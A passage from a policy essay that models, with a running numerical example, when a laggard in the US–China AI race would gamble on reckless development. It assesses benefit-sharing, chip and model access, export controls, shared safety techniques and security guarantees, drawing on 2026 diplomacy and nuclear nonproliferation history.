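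Waiting until the laggard has clearly lost could increase the benefit needed to keep it from gambling. Suppose the careful path in the running example no longer gives the laggard any chance of winning, while the odds on the reckless path stay the same. The careful path is then worth L, the value of losing, and the reckless path is worth 21 + 0.49L. For the careful path to be worth more, the benefit has to exceed 41.2, up from 26.8.

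A long lead reduces the benefit the leader must offer only if it also makes the laggard's gamble less likely to succeed. If a reckless laggard won 5% of the time, lost 65% of the time and still caused a disaster 30% of the time, a benefit above 14.3 would be enough. Aschenbrenner seems to count on such a lead, but his worry about sabotage suggests that the laggard could still gamble in other ways.

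In "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI" (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that private companies build advanced AI under government regulation and that people and governments everywhere be free to buy shares in them. A country that had fallen behind could then buy part of the leader's gains at market prices, without relying on the leader's generosity.

A country that owned enough shares in the leader's AI companies would gain from the leader's success and lose money in any general catastrophe that hurt the companies, including one it had caused. This would give it the stake in overall results that the proportional payoff requires. But the government of the country where the companies are based could seize or freeze the shares. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, as Chinese officials will know. The United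 States also screens Chinese investment in its technology companies, so a Chinese purchase on the necessary scale looks unlikely.

### A certain share against a chance of everything

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) proposes that the United States and China agree, before either knows who will win, that the winner must respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both countries would make this promise, unlike offers that only the expected winner makes to everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should want the agreement because a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having all of them.

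The average is the same in both cases, so the claim depends on how much a state values additional gains. Let u(x) be the value that a state places on getting a share x of everything. It prefers the certain share if

u(0.2) > 0.2 × u(1) + 0.8 × u(0).

This is true whenever u is concave, meaning each extra unit adds less value than the one before. A concave curve lies above the straight line between its ends, so the certain share in the middle is worth more than the average value of everything and nothing. The table sets the value of nothing at 0 and the value of everything at 1.

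| Value of a share x | Value of a certain 20% | Value of a 20% chance of everything | Certain share worth as much as the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 4% |
| x (straight line) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% |
| x² (convex) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 45% |

It is reasonable to assume that each addition to a country's material wealth is worth less to it than the one before. The first fifth of a vastly larger world economy might pay for a country's medicine, housing and early retirement, but it is harder to say what the last fifth would buy. The index of relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people usually have an index above 1, and that American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assumed 1.4. At 1.4, somebody whose wealth is 1 would accept a guaranteed 1.6 in place of a 20% chance of 100 and an 80% chance of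 staying at 1. Relying on a figure this extreme for governments would be unwise, because the index describes how people value their own consumption.

The deal can work even when the race is lopsided. With the square-root curve, a leader with a 90% chance of winning would accept a guaranteed 81% share, and a laggard with a 10% chance would accept 1%, which leaves 18% to bargain over. This surplus shrinks to zero as the leader becomes certain of winning, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that a country that has already won has no such incentive to share. Whether it would keep a promise it made earlier is a separate problem.

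Another argument for these proposals does not depend on concavity. If cooperation makes a safe outcome more likely, and the total gains are enormous, a smaller share could be worth more than either country should expect from competing. In the running example, when the laggard is reckless, it gets 21 on average and the leader gets 49, assuming the leader also gets nothing from a disaster. The remaining 30 is the average loss from disaster. Any deal that kept the laggard careful and gave it more than 21 and the leader more than 49 would leave both better off, even if neither minded risk.

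Sharing some of the gains early might also help. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people become more cautious as they grow richer, because they care more about avoiding a catastrophic loss than about an equivalent gain. A laggard already prospering from AI might therefore be less willing to risk its prosperity. As with a bank's franchise value (the value of its expected future profits), this would work only if the laggard believed its prosperity would last even if it lost the race.

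### The mutual promise in the running example

Suppose now that whoever wins the race always hands the loser a share s of the 100. Victory is then worth 100(1 − s) to the laggard and ordinary defeat is worth 100s. A disaster leaves nothing to share. The laggard gambles as long as the extra chance of winning outweighs the share it puts at risk:

0.11 × 100(1 − 2s) > 0.30 × 100s,

which simplifies to 11 > 52s, or a share below about 21.2%.

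| Share paid to the loser | Victory | Defeat | Careful path | Reckless path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 10 | 21 |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 18 | 23.8 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 26 | 26.6 |
| 25% | 75 | 25 | 30 | 28 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 35 |

At 50% it no longer matters to the laggard who wins, and a disaster is the only thing left to avoid.

The mutual promise can be smaller than the leader's one-sided promise of 26.8 and still work, because it also reduces what the laggard gets by winning. The leader does better too, getting 73.1 on average with a mutual share of 21.2% and a careful laggard, compared with 65.9 with a one-sided promise of 26.8 and 49 with no promise and a reckless laggard. The leader might therefore want such a deal for selfish reasons, provided it expects the laggard to gamble otherwise.

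The required share depends a good deal on attitudes to risk. A mutual share of 6.7% is enough if the laggard's satisfaction grows with the square root of its payoff, but the share has to exceed 34% if satisfaction grows with the square of the payoff.

The laggard also has to intend to honor its side of the promise. If it privately plans to keep everything after a victory, winning is still worth 100 to it and the threshold returns to 26.8. The leader cannot check this intention in advance, so offering the larger share would be safer.

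The calculation assumes that a disaster ruins both countries. If an accident damaged only the laggard, the leader could go on to win, and under a rule that the winner always pays the loser, it would have to pay the laggard despite the failed gamble. Disaster and defeat would then be worth the same to the laggard, so the gamble would stay attractive at every share below 50%. The agreement therefore needs an exception for a country whose recklessness caused the disaster, and a way to establish that it did.

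### When a state cares about being first

It is natural to assume that each additional gain is worth less than the last (concavity) when the gain is wealth, but this is doubtful when the gain is power. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Somebody who believed this literally would put no value on a fifth of the gains. A state that cares only about having more than its rival would prefer a 20% chance of all the gains to a guaranteed 20%, because the guaranteed share would still leave it behind.

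A less extreme state might care about its own gains and also resent its rival's. Suppose the laggard values an outcome at its own gains minus the leader's gains multiplied by a weight. At a weight of 0, it ignores the leader's gains, and at a weight of 1, it cares only about the difference between its gains and the leader's. The mutual share needed to stop the gamble rises with this weight.

| Weight on the rival's gains | Share needed to stop the gamble |
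|---|---|
| 0 | 21% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 50% |

The required share rises with the weight because a disaster ruins the leader too. With a weight of 1 and a share of 20%, losing without a disaster leaves the laggard with 20 and the leader with 80, which the laggard counts as −60. A disaster leaves both with nothing, which the laggard counts as 0, so it would prefer the disaster. If a disaster hurt only the laggard, and the leader went on to win and paid it nothing, the required share would be 21% at every weight.

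Making the total gains larger does not help with a state that cares only about the gap between itself and its rival. If AI produces ten times as much and the shares stay the same, the gap grows tenfold. If both countries care only about the gap, no agreement can make both better off, because any change that benefits one harms the other equally.

A country that comes second has reason to care how far behind it is, even if it receives a share of the gains. The leader could use its advantage to threaten it, and a rich country may still be unable to defend itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how one country could use a temporary technological lead to seize resources in space and come to dominate the rest without making anyone poorer. A laggard with a guaranteed income would have reason to fear this, since the leader could later stop paying.

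Benefit-sharing in the narrow sense, such as giving the laggard money, medicines or help against cyberattacks, leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged. Power-sharing changes the balance, for instance by giving the laggard a vote on how the leader uses its most advanced systems. The two overlap, because a large enough sum of money is itself a source of power if the leader cannot take it back.

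A laggard that fears domination will probably want some power-sharing, the concession a leader will least want to make. Under the mutual share of 50%, an extreme case, a leader that cared only about its own payoff would get 50, compared with 49 from racing a reckless laggard, so it would have almost no reason to agree. A leader that also cared even slightly about staying ahead would refuse.

Rulers may also value their country's rank more than their citizens do, so a share of the gains that would satisfy the population might leave the rulers, who decide whether to gamble, as desperate as before.

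### The 2026 talks

In 2026, diplomacy over the AI race was mostly about its speed. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Pacing means slowing progress enough for safety work to keep up. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the government use its official dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapidly improving AI and prepare ways to verify compliance. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, argued before talks in September that pacing would require mutual self-interest but not mutual trust.

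*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a three-step plan. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this was possible and they could verify compliance. Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, because supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

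The steps Amodei lists include no share of the gains for a country that agrees to slow down. He also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. This fits Anthropic's earlier position. Its *2028*, published in May 2026, called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Beijing could see a plan that slows everyone and preserves the American lead as a request to stay second.

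Suspicion of this kind was already public. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reported that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise. After Amodei's essay appeared, Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) covered objections to the restrictions on China that he wanted alongside pacing. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its article is weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks of pacing.

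Thorbecke argued that talks on AI risk should stay separate from the rest of the economic contest, and that neither side should seek a package deal. This would let the talks continue during a trade dispute. But a benefit that depends on restraint is by definition a package deal, so separate talks could not change what a country gets if it comes second.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) predict that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore propose a mutual deal, and want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get it. If their prediction is right, the bargains in "Machines of Loving Grace" and "Situational Awareness" would probably fail no matter how large the benefits were, because both require the rival to stop competing.

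A threat to hold back the laggard's progress would reduce what the leader has to offer in a deal. Suppose that carrying it out would halve the laggard's chance of winning on either path and turn the lost victories into ordinary defeats. Refusing the deal and gambling would then be worth 10.5 to the laggard instead of 21, so it should settle for less. But if it refused anyway, it would still prefer the reckless path, worth 10.5, to the careful one, worth 5, and the risk of disaster would still be 30%. The leader would have improved its own chance of winning without making the race safer, and a laggard closer to certain defeat has more reason to look for other gambles, such as sabotage.

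The two governments have agreed on much less than this. In mid-September, Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

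On 10 November Bessent said that in the dialogue the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump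 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

None of these accounts mentions sharing income, profits or other gains from AI, and no official offer from either side appears to include them. American policy was moving the other way, since the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting.

Incident alerts and human control of weapons would be worth having in any race because they could prevent accidents and misunderstandings. But they would not make losing any less bad, so a government that already feared defeat would have the same reason to gamble as before.

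The closest thing to a shared gain in the talks was ordinary trade. The two countries have proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other, covering goods such as farm products and consumer items. Neither government has made the proposal depend on how the other develops AI. AsiaOne reported that a decision on the cuts and the wider tariff truce would probably have to wait for a fourth meeting in Miami in mid-December.

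## Access to AI models and chips on conditions

Trade in AI models and the chips that run them matters much more to an AI race than tariff cuts on farm products. Under managed access, a leader could let a laggard use or buy these on terms that the leader can monitor and revoke. The laggard would benefit before the race ended, so it would have less need to trust a promise about what happens afterwards. But the access might help it win by gambling, much as the CIRUS reactor helped India build a bomb.

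### Four kinds of access

GovAI's report on benefit-sharing separates access to finished systems from the resources that go into them. Access to finished systems is easier to control:

| Form of access | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can shut off | Use in training the laggard's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model through an online service | Requests and answers | All further use | Indirect, by copying the answers |
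| Rented computing power abroad | The customer and the amount of use | Further use, but not models already trained | Direct |
| Chips below the frontier | The buyer, and perhaps the chips' location | Future deliveries and support | Depends on the chip |
| Shared safety techniques | Very little | Nothing already shared | Usually small |

A laggard that uses the leader's models through an online service gets many of the practical benefits of AI, such as cheaper software and faster research, without getting the models themselves. But a customer can collect a model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The laggard's government may also dislike letting a foreign supplier read whatever domestic companies type.

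Anthropic does not offer China this kind of access. In September 2025 it barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities from access, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee by the company's head of national security (Chhabra, 2025).

Renting chips in a foreign data centre gives the laggard real training capacity. The data centre's owner can measure how much computing a customer uses but usually doesn't know what the customer is training. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asia on chips that American export rules keep out of China. The rules allow this because they cover the sale of chips, not their remote use. The decision to end the rental is therefore left to the data centre company, which would lose a large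 customer if it did so.

Access is hardest to take back when a chip is sold outright. Some chips are also much more useful for training than others. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designed its H20 chip for China to comply with export limits. The H20 has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's H200, but its memory is more than four-fifths as fast, so it is much better at running finished models (inference) than at training new ones.

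### When access helps the gamble

In the running example, a benefit of 30 that a disaster destroys keeps the laggard careful, by 37 to 35.7. Suppose the benefit is access to chips, and the chips also help the laggard's reckless programme. Without them, that programme wins 30% of the time when it avoids a disaster. If the chips raise this to 40%, the reckless path is worth

0.7 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30) = 40.6,

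and the laggard gambles again. If the chips also raise the careful path's chance of winning from 10% to 20%, that path is worth

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44,

and the laggard stays careful.

| What the access does | Careful path | Reckless path | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 10 | 21 | 49% |
| Worth 30 and helps neither path | 37 | 35.7 | 90% |
| Worth 30 and helps only the reckless path | 37 | 40.6 | 42% |
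| Worth 30 and helps both paths | 44 | 40.6 | 80% |

An extra ten points are worth more on the careful path, because a disaster cancels them 30% of the time on the reckless path. Access that helps both paths equally therefore favours caution. But if access helps only the reckless path, a rise of 2.7 points, from 30% to 32.7%, is enough to make the gamble worthwhile. The leader could offset the full ten-point rise by making the access worth more than 37.5.

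A reckless developer could use a shipment of chips to train a larger model sooner. But a developer short of computing power may skip safety tests because each test delays training, and more chips would let it run those tests with less delay. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. A supplier could try to favour safety testing by renting out computing power reserved for it, though the supplier would need to see enough of the work to know that the customer was not training a model instead.

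Access that helps both paths reduces the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 80%. The leader should accept this if the alternative is a reckless laggard, against which it wins only 49% of the time. If the laggard would be careful anyway, the leader loses ten percentage points and gains nothing in return. Much of the disagreement over chip sales could therefore come from different views of what China would do without them, though hardly anyone in the American debate describes it this way.

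### American chips in China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 but has repeatedly changed the limits. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, which halted sales. It agreed in July to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the H20, and they discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

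President Trump then decided to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that since January the US government has considered applications to sell the H200 individually, subject to security conditions. The government also charges a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from a Taiwanese factory to China.

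In May 2026 Reuters reported that the United States had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

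Volumes stayed low mainly because of the Chinese government. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries in August. Each company's American licence apparently covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. By early November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). China reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total.

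Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said without explaining why that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

These sales gave the buyers little reason to be cautious, because the reported conditions do not concern how carefully they develop AI. A Chinese company that skipped its safety tests would keep its licence. The policy followed trade negotiations and months of lobbying by Nvidia. In the running example, the chips would be a benefit that only a disaster might destroy.

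Even the security conditions look loose. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department cleared a Beijing firm to assemble H200 servers, although the firm had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company. If the department missed these problems, it is unlikely to find out how a customer trains its models.

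Smuggling weakens the controls further. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A laggard that can get chips illegally loses less when the supplier cuts off legal sales.

Congress may soon tighten the rules. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not become law as of 4 December. The three bills would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. They would also target Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced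 chips.

One of the bills would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia already has software for this purpose, Fleet Intelligence, and plans to require many cloud companies outside the United States to use it. Tracking can show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not whether its owner is training a model recklessly, so a supplier that wanted to reward caution would need to inspect the training.

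### Whether sales keep China dependent

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended H20 sales by arguing that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Programmers who use Nvidia's chips also build on its software, so changing suppliers later is expensive. Each sale may also take revenue from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, argues more broadly that the United States benefits when the world's AI runs on American technology, provided Americans get the best chips first and in the largest numbers.

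Dependence could also help prevent a gamble, as Taiwan's reliance on American-controlled fuel helped restrain its nuclear programme. If Chinese hospitals, factories and offices came to rely on American chips, the threat of losing them might have some influence on Beijing's decisions.

Chhabra argues that the Chinese government will not allow this to happen. He says it wants to be independent of foreign supplies while other countries depend on Chinese ones. American chips would cover China's shortages only until its own industry could compete, as he says happened with equipment for 5G mobile networks.

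The government's behaviour in 2026 fits this description fairly well. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it was allowing some H200 purchases to ease a temporary shortage of training capacity while still pursuing self-sufficiency. Officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritise Chinese chips for inference.

This is nearly the reverse of what a supplier hoping for restraint would want. Companies need chips for inference for as long as customers use their models, so relying on American chips for inference would give China a lasting reason to keep the supply open. Beijing was limiting that reliance while accepting training chips, which do more for its position in the race.

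Chinese companies are much keener to buy. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion. So Lutnick's argument may be right about the companies but wrong about the government, and it is the government that would have to fear losing the chips.

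Anthropic wants the United States to tighten its controls by acting against smuggling, distillation and the use of foreign data centres, and by closing gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate from another study that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic thinks acting now could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

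Critics often object that controls push China to build its own chips faster. Anthropic answers that China began its major chip programmes years before the controls, and that they have still not caught up. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that imports would slow self-sufficiency. If both points are right, controls do little to speed up China's chip industry and sales do little to slow it. Nvidia, which sells chips, and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, both have commercial interests in this argument.

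Anthropic also expects a large American lead to make safety talks more productive, because companies and governments in a close race feel pressure to skip precautions. Even if that is true, a rival that has fallen far behind and become desperate could still be a problem. Race models examine how the size of the gap affects risk-taking.

In the running example, controls that halved the laggard's chance of winning on both paths would, like throttling, fail to stop it gambling. But the benefit needed to stop it would fall from 26.8 to about 15.5. A leader could therefore restrict chips and offer something else, such as cheap use of its models through a monitored service. Anthropic's proposals would restrict both chips and models, so they contain little that China would lose by gambling.

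### The supplier's switch

The threat of cutting off access can outweigh the help that access gives to a gamble. Take again the case in which access is worth 30 and helps only the reckless path. If q is the chance that the supplier detects recklessness and withdraws the whole benefit, the reckless path is worth

28 + 0.42 × 30 × (1 − q).

The careful path is worth 37, so q has to exceed about 29%. This assumes that the supplier acts too late to undo the help with training. The amount of detection needed changes with what the supplier can still take back:

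| What the supplier takes back | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| The whole benefit, and the help with training | 18% |
| The whole benefit, but not the help with training | 29% |
| Half of the benefit, but not the help with training | 57% |

The first row resembles rented computing power that the supplier cuts off early in a training run. Chips already in the laggard's data centres are closer to the last row. They need much better monitoring than rented chips, but the supplier can see less of what their owner does with them.

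The laggard also has to consider whether the supplier might cut it off for some other reason, such as a trade dispute or a change of government. Suppose access is worth 30 and helps neither path, and the supplier detects no gambles. The laggard will then gamble if there is at least an 11% chance that it will lose access however it behaves. If the supplier detected every gamble, the laggard would tolerate a chance of up to 59% before gambling.

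A Chinese official would have good reason to put the risk above 11%. In 2025, the United States halted H20 sales and then agreed to resume them within about three months. The H200 went from banned to licensed to no longer shipping in about a year, and Congress may soon be able to block licences too. This makes it easier to understand why China has refused to admit most of the waiting chips, even though its companies could use them.

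A laggard that distrusts the supplier's off switch will try to build its own supply, which makes the switch less effective. Suppose access is worth 15 and the supplier detects every gamble. The laggard stays careful because caution is worth 23.5 to it and gambling is worth 21. If its own factories could replace half of the benefit it loses when access is cut off, gambling would be worth 24.7 and the laggard would gamble.

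The leader can try to prevent this by withholding the machines that make chips. One bill before Congress would restrict the sale and servicing of equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. This might keep China dependent for longer, but it would also give China more reason to think that the United States means to hold it back no matter how carefully it behaves.

Self-sufficiency has some benefit for safety. If a laggard has a prosperous AI industry of its own, the leader has less influence over it because no foreign supplier can take that industry away. But the laggard also has more reason to be careful, because it could lose the industry in a disaster.

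### Sharing safety techniques

Safety techniques include methods for testing whether a model is dangerous, monitoring it while it runs and training it to refuse harmful requests. A leading state has its own reasons to share them if an accident abroad could harm it. The exchange of testing methods planned in the US–China dialogue would be a small start.

There seems to be plenty to share. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures mostly concern people misusing a model. They are weaker evidence of how well a laboratory would control a system more capable than any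 it had built before.

Making a gamble safer can also make it more tempting. With a benefit of 30 that a disaster destroys, the careful path is worth 37 and the reckless path is worth 51 × (1 − d), where d is the chance of disaster. At 30%, the reckless path is worth 35.7, so the laggard stays careful. If a shared technique reduces d to 25%, the reckless path is worth 38.25, so the laggard switches to it. The example assumes the careful path carries no risk of disaster, so the switch raises the chance of disaster from zero to 25%. If the laggard was going to gamble anyway, the same technique would reduce that chance from 30% to 25%.

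A technique that makes careful work faster avoids this problem. In the same example, if it also raised the careful path's chance of winning from 10% to 12%, that path would be worth 38.4 and the laggard would narrowly prefer it. Automated safety tests that take a day instead of a month might have this effect. The leader should also check whether a technique makes models more capable. Training on human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, did much to turn language models into useful commercial products.

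The recipient may also distrust the help. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. The United States did not share the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of its own bombs, and Pakistani officials feared that any American-made locks might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. The Chinese regulators who questioned Nvidia about the H20 had a similar worry about remote controls, which Nvidia denied building into its chips. The laggard is less likely to distrust published methods that its own engineers can check and implement, but the leader cannot switch off what those engineers build.

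## Security guarantees to weaker states and how they have fared

Officials who suspected hidden switches in American equipment feared what the United States might do to them later. A state that is behind in an AI race may have a bigger fear of the same kind, that the winner will attack it or overthrow its government. Money and technology are worth little to a government that expects to be destroyed, so it may care more about a security guarantee, which can be a promise not to attack a state or to defend it.

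### What a rival can promise

A negative security assurance is a promise not to attack a state. A positive one is a promise to help defend it, such as NATO members have made to each other. President Kennedy gave a negative assurance in October 1962, when he offered not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. The promise was informal and Cuba never accepted the inspections he wanted, but the United States did not invade Cuba during the rest of the Cold War.

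The leader in an AI race can promise not to attack the laggard. It could also promise to defend the laggard against other countries, but the laggard probably doesn't fear them. Only a third state could protect the laggard from the leader, and no third state could do so if the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage.

In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) describes "coercive assurance", a state's promise not to carry out its threat if the other side meets its demands. This is harder to make believable than a plain promise of peace, because the state wants the other side both to take the threat seriously and to trust that complying will end it.

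### When losing means destruction

The running example has so far put defeat at 0, no worse than a disaster. Suppose instead that the laggard expects the winner to conquer it, and values defeat at −50. Disaster stays at 0, because a catastrophe that crippled both countries would at least leave the laggard unconquered. The two paths are now worth

careful: 0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × (−50) = −35

reckless: 0.21 × 100 + 0.49 × (−50) + 0.30 × 0 = −3.5

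The advantage of gambling has grown from 11 to 31.5. Of that 31.5, 16.5 comes from the extra chance of winning and 15 comes from the disasters, because each disaster replaces a defeat that the laggard fears more. The laggard would now gamble even if gambling did not improve its chance of winning.

If the laggard fully believed a guarantee against attack, the value it places on defeat would rise to 0 and the advantage of gambling would fall back to 11, a large improvement, but the laggard would still gamble. To prevent this, the leader would still have to add a material benefit worth more than 26.8 that a disaster would destroy.

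Without the guarantee, the benefit would have to be worth 76.8 to lift defeat from −50 to the same level. The laggard would also have to believe that a country about to conquer it would still pay. Conquest would more likely end the payments, so the benefit needed depends heavily on how much the laggard trusts the guarantee. The table assumes that an attack leaves the laggard at −50, whatever else the leader had promised.

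| Chance, in the laggard's view, that the leader keeps its promise not to attack | Benefit needed to stop the gamble |
|---|---|
| 100% | 26.8 |
| 90% | 35.4 |
| 75% | 52.4 |
| 50% | 103.7 |

If the laggard thinks the odds of an attack are even, the leader would have to offer more than victory is worth, and if the laggard is sure that an attack will come, no offer is enough.

### Guarantees between allies

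Most of the statistical evidence on security guarantees concerns promises to defend an ally. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) compared many countries and examined South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s as a case study. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce a state's inclination to seek nuclear weapons. South Korea is a useful case because its guarantee weakened during that period. The United States withdrew one of its two army divisions there in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee's government began secret work towards a bomb around that time.

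Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, compared different kinds of commitment and found strong evidence that stationing a protector's nuclear weapons on an ally's territory reduces the ally's motive to build its own. He found only very limited evidence that alliances have this effect, and none that foreign troops do. A threatened state may turn down the weapons, however, because they could drag it into a war.

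The two studies can be reconciled if a treaty reassures an ally only when something concrete backs it up. Consistent with this, Narang found in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* that allies of nuclear powers were less likely to pursue a bomb, and spent less on defence, when the alliance had more precise terms and closer military institutions. But a protector may reserve such alliances for countries it already trusts. There are also few cases. Miller's data on nuclear energy contained only 15 new weapons programmes in 47 years, so classifying a few countries differently could change the results.

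West Germany pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969 despite having American protection. Gerzhoy argues from this history in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that a protector may have to threaten to abandon its ally, as well as promise to defend it, to keep it from seeking such weapons. A leader in AI could not use this threat against a rival it does not protect.

All of these promises came from allies. The United States wanted West Germany and South Korea to survive, and losing them would have damaged its position. A state leading in AI might be content to see its rival collapse, so the rival would need some other reason to believe its promise.

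The effect of a guarantee also depends on how powerful the laggard is. Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that the states that decided they needed the bomb were either very powerful, or weak and without an ironclad guarantee. A guarantee can change a weak state's decision. China, the most likely laggard in AI, is closer to the powerful kind, and it would be unusual for such a state to rely on a rival's promise for its safety.

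### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine could not immediately use them. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return it received fuel for its nuclear power stations, money to dismantle missiles, and the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum.

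Russia, Britain and the United States signed it with Ukraine on 5 December 1994. It has six points:

1. The three powers will respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
2. They will not threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows.
3. They will not use economic pressure to make it give up its sovereign rights.
4. They will seek immediate help from the UN Security Council if somebody attacks or threatens Ukraine with nuclear weapons.
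5. They will not use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacks them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state.
6. All four countries will consult if a question arises about these commitments.

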